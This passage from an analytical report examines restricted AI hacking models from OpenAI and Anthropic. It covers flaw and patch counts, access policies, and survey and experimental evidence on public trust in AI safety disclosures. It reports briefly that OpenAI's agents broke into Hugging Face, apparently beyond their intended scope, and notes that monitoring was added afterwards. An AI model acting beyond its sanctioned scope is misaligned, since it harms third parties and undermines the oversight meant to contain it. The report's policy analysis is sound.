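On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for approved defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, an obvious priority after the Hugging Face breach. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) says OpenAI also added monitoring and more frequent check-ins during risky work.

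### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count is based on only 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways. The partners checked their own software, so outsiders can't repeat the count.

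The total, including flaws found in Anthropic's own scans, was about 135,000. Developers had released just over 9,300 patches by October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 7% of the total, though the share could be higher if some partners did not report their repairs.

More detail is available for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The company reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after each project. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

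| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched almost tripled. Some of these reports don't require a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, and it may miss patches that maintainers release unannounced.

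Anthropic also has a backlog of flaws to report. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were already known or unlikely to get a fix, but Anthropic says it hasn't reported many others because it lacks the capacity. A list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws in widely used software would be very valuable to a thief, and the list grows whenever the models find flaws faster than people can deal with them.

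In an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average can include only patched flaws, so the typical wait was probably much longer.

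Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that a shortage of people to check and repair flaws holds back open-source projects more than a shortage of powerful models does.

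OpenAI's open-source project, Patch the Planet, prepares repairs as well as reports. Specialists from the security firm Trail of Bits and elsewhere review the work before maintainers decide whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers accepted. The accepted patches equal 24% of the issues, twice Anthropic's rate for reported flaws, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's 1,885 issues include findings that still needed checking and OpenAI chose a much smaller set of projects.

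None of these figures measures how many people are safer. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a patch may not be widely installed, and OpenAI counts patches that maintainers have accepted, which may not have reached any users. Makers of software that updates automatically often know what share of users run each version. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask their members to report that share for each patch for a serious flaw, 30 and 90 days after its release.

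### What outside checks found

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's headline numbers with its public ledger of individual flaws. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. About five months after the launch, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its ledger showed only 202. Anthropic's lists leave out advisories for flaws it hasn't yet made public. That may explain why some advisories were missing, but it doesn't obviously explain the two different counts of patched flaws.

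Garrity also found that Claude overrated the severity of the flaws. Of those that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Eighteen flaws were patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had already found them. That is good for users, but it also suggests that attackers could find the same flaws while a report waits for review.

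Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Curl's results may be unusual, since outside firms have confirmed 94% of the open-source findings they reviewed. But Anthropic hired those firms, and a real flaw may not be worth fixing.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws. It partly answers the complaint by publishing a digital fingerprint of each of its own findings, so anyone can later check that the published details match what it recorded. Readers can't tell from the fingerprints whether a flaw is serious,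 and the partners' 129,000 findings have no fingerprints.

OpenAI's latest results also need checking. The Vanguard USA relays two incompatible press accounts of GPT-6 Cyber's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. According to one, the model wrote attack code for 948 vulnerabilities, all since patched. The other makes the much weaker claim that OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential issues.

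### Who had to wait

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners. Anthropic said power, water and healthcare organisations weren't well represented until the June expansion. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Foreign institutions also waited for access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got it in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). In September, UK AISI still didn't have Mythos 5.1. Because the US government takes part in reviewing the top tier, a foreign company that tests power grids may need approval from American officials as well as from Anthropic.

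Even after its expansion, Glasswing had only about 200 members. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

Both developers have since tried to reach smaller defenders. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it aims to use up within six months. It gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither money nor access to a model.

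In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund provides Claude credits, which help maintainers who want a model to draft patches but don't pay them for the time they spend checking those patches. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. In October it launched free opt-in scans for projects, which at least let maintainers decide whether they want more reports.

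Independent researchers have gained less. Some told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model without proving their identity and then remove its safeguards.

### Whether AI companies should choose

Giving access first to the makers of widely used software can be fair even to people who are left out. When Mozilla fixes Firefox or a maintainer fixes the Linux kernel, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals and foreign governments that never had access to the model. Admitting 50 of these software makers could protect more people than admitting 5,000 small companies, with less risk of a leak.

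This argument is much weaker for organisations that mainly need to protect their own systems. A community bank running old, custom-built software gets nothing from a Firefox patch, and if a large competitor has early access, only the competitor becomes safer. Security firms also gain commercially. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are in both companies' programmes and sell protection to organisations that can't get the models directly.

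Private companies are also deciding whose safety is urgent, and the people affected by those decisions have no say in them and little information about them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but to the same company. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body combining public and private organisations might eventually be best suited to do this work.

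Such a body could publish its admission criteria, hear appeals and admit organisations that aren't valuable customers. But it would take time to set up, and in April Anthropic had a model it considered too dangerous to sell. It was reasonable for Anthropic to choose the first members itself as an emergency measure. This is harder to justify now that the programmes are permanent and take routine applications.

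### How long the head start lasts

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking tasks. Counting from the April announcement, a head start of that length would have ended between 7 August and 7 November. In June, Anthropic was more optimistic and expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

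According to the dashboard, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported open-source flaws by five days before the later UK AISI date. They had patched about 23 a week since May, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and some patches go uncounted. But even if half the remaining reports needed no action, the rest would take almost two years.

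If an equally capable open model appeared, attackers would still need time to find the flaws and turn them into working attacks. Searching at this scale is also expensive. OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, according to the TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. However, defenders have to fix every flaw, and an attacker may need only one good one.

A few months of early access seems to be enough for a company like Mozilla to fix flaws, since it has paid staff and can send updates straight to its users, but it is too short for volunteers with hundreds of reports to read or a water company that can't easily switch off its equipment to install a patch. New models such as GPT-6 Cyber give defenders another head start, but they also find more flaws to repair.

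Developers could make better use of the early-access period by paying for more people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. In October, Anthropic (2026) said its partners had found many vulnerabilities but acknowledged that cyber risk hadn't yet fallen enough.

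## What is known about the effect on public trust

Most people will never use a restricted hacking model or inspect a developer's safeguards, so they have to rely on what others tell them. In surveys, Americans report little trust in AI companies and strong support for independent tests and published results. The surveys don't show whether publishing results would increase that trust, and some results ought to reduce it.

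### Trust and trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. Trust is an attitude that surveys can measure, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or organisation being trusted, which O'Neill later described as competence, honesty and reliability. To find out whether a developer is trustworthy, somebody has to inspect it, for example by checking whether its filter blocks as many attacks as the company claims.

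O'Neill didn't think more trust was a good aim in itself, because it is a mistake to trust someone who doesn't deserve it. She also doubted that transparency would help much. Institutions were publishing more than ever, but people didn't seem to trust them more. Readers struggle to judge large amounts of unsorted information, and officials may write evasively if they know the public will see everything. She thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did.

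A developer that publishes a bad result may therefore lose trust for a good reason. In the invented biology test, a reader who learns that the jailbreak still works one time in ten should trust the safeguards less than a reader who is told only that the developer has "addressed" it.

Average trust is a poor measure of whether disclosure works. Suppose six of ten developers have sound safeguards and four don't. The public can't tell them apart and gives each a trust rating of 50 out of 100. Careful audits then raise the six sound developers to 65 and lower the other four to 20. The average falls to 47, even though the public now trusts the sound developers much more than the others. A safety label that any developer could buy might raise all ten to 60, which would look better in a survey but leave people no better at telling which developers have sound safeguards.

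### Whom Americans want to test AI

In 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in technology, asked American adults who should test AI systems before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% each company. These figures total more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one tester. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government, so the result doesn't show that people who preferred independent experts opposed government testing.

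When a Fox News poll asked registered voters who should oversee AI, 61% chose state governments, Congress or the president, and 28% chose the industry itself. The industry was the most common single answer because the poll split government into three options.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults would require companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". The same share would require independent review before release. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found nearly as much support for independent safety standards, even though respondents were told that such standards might slow AI development.

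Campaign groups have published similar findings. A poll by the advocacy group ARI found that most Republican voters preferred mandatory tests, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), technology companies came fourth among the bodies that Americans wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Both groups have an interest in such results, but other pollsters' figures suggest that neutral questions would have produced similar ones. Even Anthropic's survey found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% for independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*.

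The table gives the main results on testing and oversight, all from the United States.

| Source | Sponsor | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and SCSP | 2025; adults | Who should test AI before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Fox News | Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
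| The Hill | ARI | Published May 2026; Republican voters | Should tests be mandatory? | Mandatory 71%, voluntary 17%, no tests 12% |
| Verasight | Verasight | 18–19 June 2026; 1,690 adults | Should companies have to publish safety test results? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
| Quinnipiac University | Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026; adults | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

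None of these questions included the risk that a published result could help an attacker or spoil a test. The 89% who want publication may not have been thinking of a report that identifies a working jailbreak, so the surveys don't show that the public would reject tiered access. The questions also left "independent" undefined, so the surveys don't show whether people who want independent experts would be satisfied with an evaluator if the developer chose it and could redact its report.

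### Distrust of the government

The Verasight poll took place during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model's safety, evidently the dispute that had just taken Fable 5 offline. Asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Only 51% of respondents had heard of Claude, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), so it isn't surprising that most couldn't judge a dispute about one version of it.

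More people trusted the government than Anthropic, but that doesn't mean they trusted it much. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% distrusted companies to use AI responsibly. When Verasight asked who should generally decide safety disputes, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies. Someone can doubt both the government and the developer but still prefer that the developer not make the final decision about its own product.

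Confidence in the government to regulate AI also depends heavily on party. The table gives the share of each party's supporters, including people who lean towards it, who have little or no such confidence. The figures come from the data behind Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
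| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. The most likely explanation is that many people were judging the administration rather than the quality of its AI testing, which they knew very little about. If so, publishing more of CAISI's results might do little to persuade people who distrust the president. Both surveys came before the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, so they can't show what effect that had.

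### Opinion after the breaches of summer 2026

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. To find out whether this changed public opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after. Quinnipiac did this for a general question about AI, but not for trust in developers. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

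In a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 percentage points, so the rise could be chance. The August poll was also taken after OpenAI's announcement, so the comparison would miss any immediate reaction to it.

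Other polls show only that distrust was high afterwards. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a 16–18 September poll of 2,051 adults, found that people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own.

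These attitudes could have many causes. In the weeks before the September polls, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the danger of AI, and Amodei called for slower development. Distrust was also common before the breach. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 American adults, found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged from the year before. Trust was also low in Australia, where 4% of respondents to a survey released by the privacy regulator in May thought AI companies were worthy of their trust, according to Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don’t trust it*. That survey was about privacy, so it may not reflect what Australians think of safety tests.

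A better measurement may still be possible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement. Of these, 1,241 had also answered in February or March. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points, so the survey can detect a large change in opinion. If the centre surveyed the same people again, it could measure how their views had changed since the breach, but it could measure a change in trust in developers only if it had asked about that trust before the breach.

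### Experiments with labels and explanations

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of a disclosure from the effect of other news. Researchers can isolate it in experiments by randomly assigning people to see different information, but the best-known experiments are about everyday uses of AI rather than tests for dangerous abilities.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues asked 302 people about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A certification label significantly increased their trust and their willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. But participants judged described situations, so the study can't show whether a label would lead them to trust good systems more than bad ones. If a label raises trust equally regardless of how thorough the audit was, a company has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

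Even an explanation that contains no useful information may increase trust. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), using a program that gave nutrition advice. They split 30 people into three groups, which received no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but with only about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference.

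More information can also reduce trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 students on an online course who received grades from an algorithm that processed their classmates' assessments. Students who got lower grades than they expected trusted the algorithm less, unless they were given an explanation of how it worked. Too much information eroded their trust again. The students who lost trust after seeing the details may have noticed real weaknesses in the grading, so O'Neill's distinction is a good reason for developers not to respond to this finding by publishing only a short summary.

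These experiments are weak evidence about system cards. A student who reads about her own grade has a personal reason to pay attention and some ability to judge whether it is fair. Someone who reads that a model scored 62% on a virology test usually has neither. The experiments also measured immediate reactions, while trust in a developer grows or declines over years.

### How findings reach the public

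Few people are likely to read a system card, so the public probably learns about safety tests mostly from journalists, researchers and officials. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development. In Verasight's June poll, most respondents didn't know enough about the dispute over the Anthropic model to take a side. The polls covered different subjects, but a simple call from famous companies is easier to follow than a technical dispute.

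The people who pass on a finding can also change its meaning. Press accounts of GPT-6 Cyber's work on Linux, for example, differed on whether the model had written attack code or OpenAI had only prepared patches, so a reader's opinion of the model could depend on which account she saw. But a specialist can notice something most readers would miss, as METR did when it found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

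Officials also use published findings. California's attorney general quoted OpenAI's own reports in his lawsuit, and people who never saw those reports may have heard about the suit. A disclosure can therefore reach a wide audience. This case doesn't show how much that affects trust, however. The polls found that people had heard news about AI, but they didn't measure whether a particular test result changed anyone's mind.

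### An experiment on tiered access

None of these studies compares different tiers of access, but a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write ten versions of a report on the invented biology model. In five, the safeguards would be sound and stop 99% of attacks. In the other five, they would stop only 90%. Within each set of five, the evidence would reach readers in a different way:

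1. The developer publishes a short summary and nobody outside sees the evidence.
2. The developer publishes everything except dangerous details.
3. An outside evaluator sees everything and publishes its own conclusion.
4. An outside evaluator sees everything, but the developer approves its report.
5. A government institute sees everything and announces only that it has tested the model.

Each participant would read one randomly chosen version, then rate their trust in the safeguards from 0 to 100. The most important result would be the gap between the ratings for sound and weak safeguards. If independent review raised both ratings by 15 points, it would have increased trust without helping people tell sound safeguards from weak ones. It would have helped if it raised trust in the sound safeguards and lowered trust in the weak ones.

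Researchers would need about 200 people per version, or 2,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that one arrangement produced a gap 10 points wider than another. To detect a 5-point difference, they would need nearly 8,000 in total. Both figures assume that ratings typically vary by about 25 points from person to person.

The researchers could then run a more realistic test, in which journalists write news stories from the material available under each arrangement and a new group of participants reads them. This would show whether a difference in the evidence remains after journalists report it. The test would need many journalists, because with only one or two per arrangement, the results might reflect who writes more clearly.

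A month later, the researchers could tell some participants that the model's safeguards had failed and ask them for another rating. Trust might fall most steeply under an arrangement that produced high trust at first, particularly if people learn that the developer knew about the weakness and kept it out of the report.
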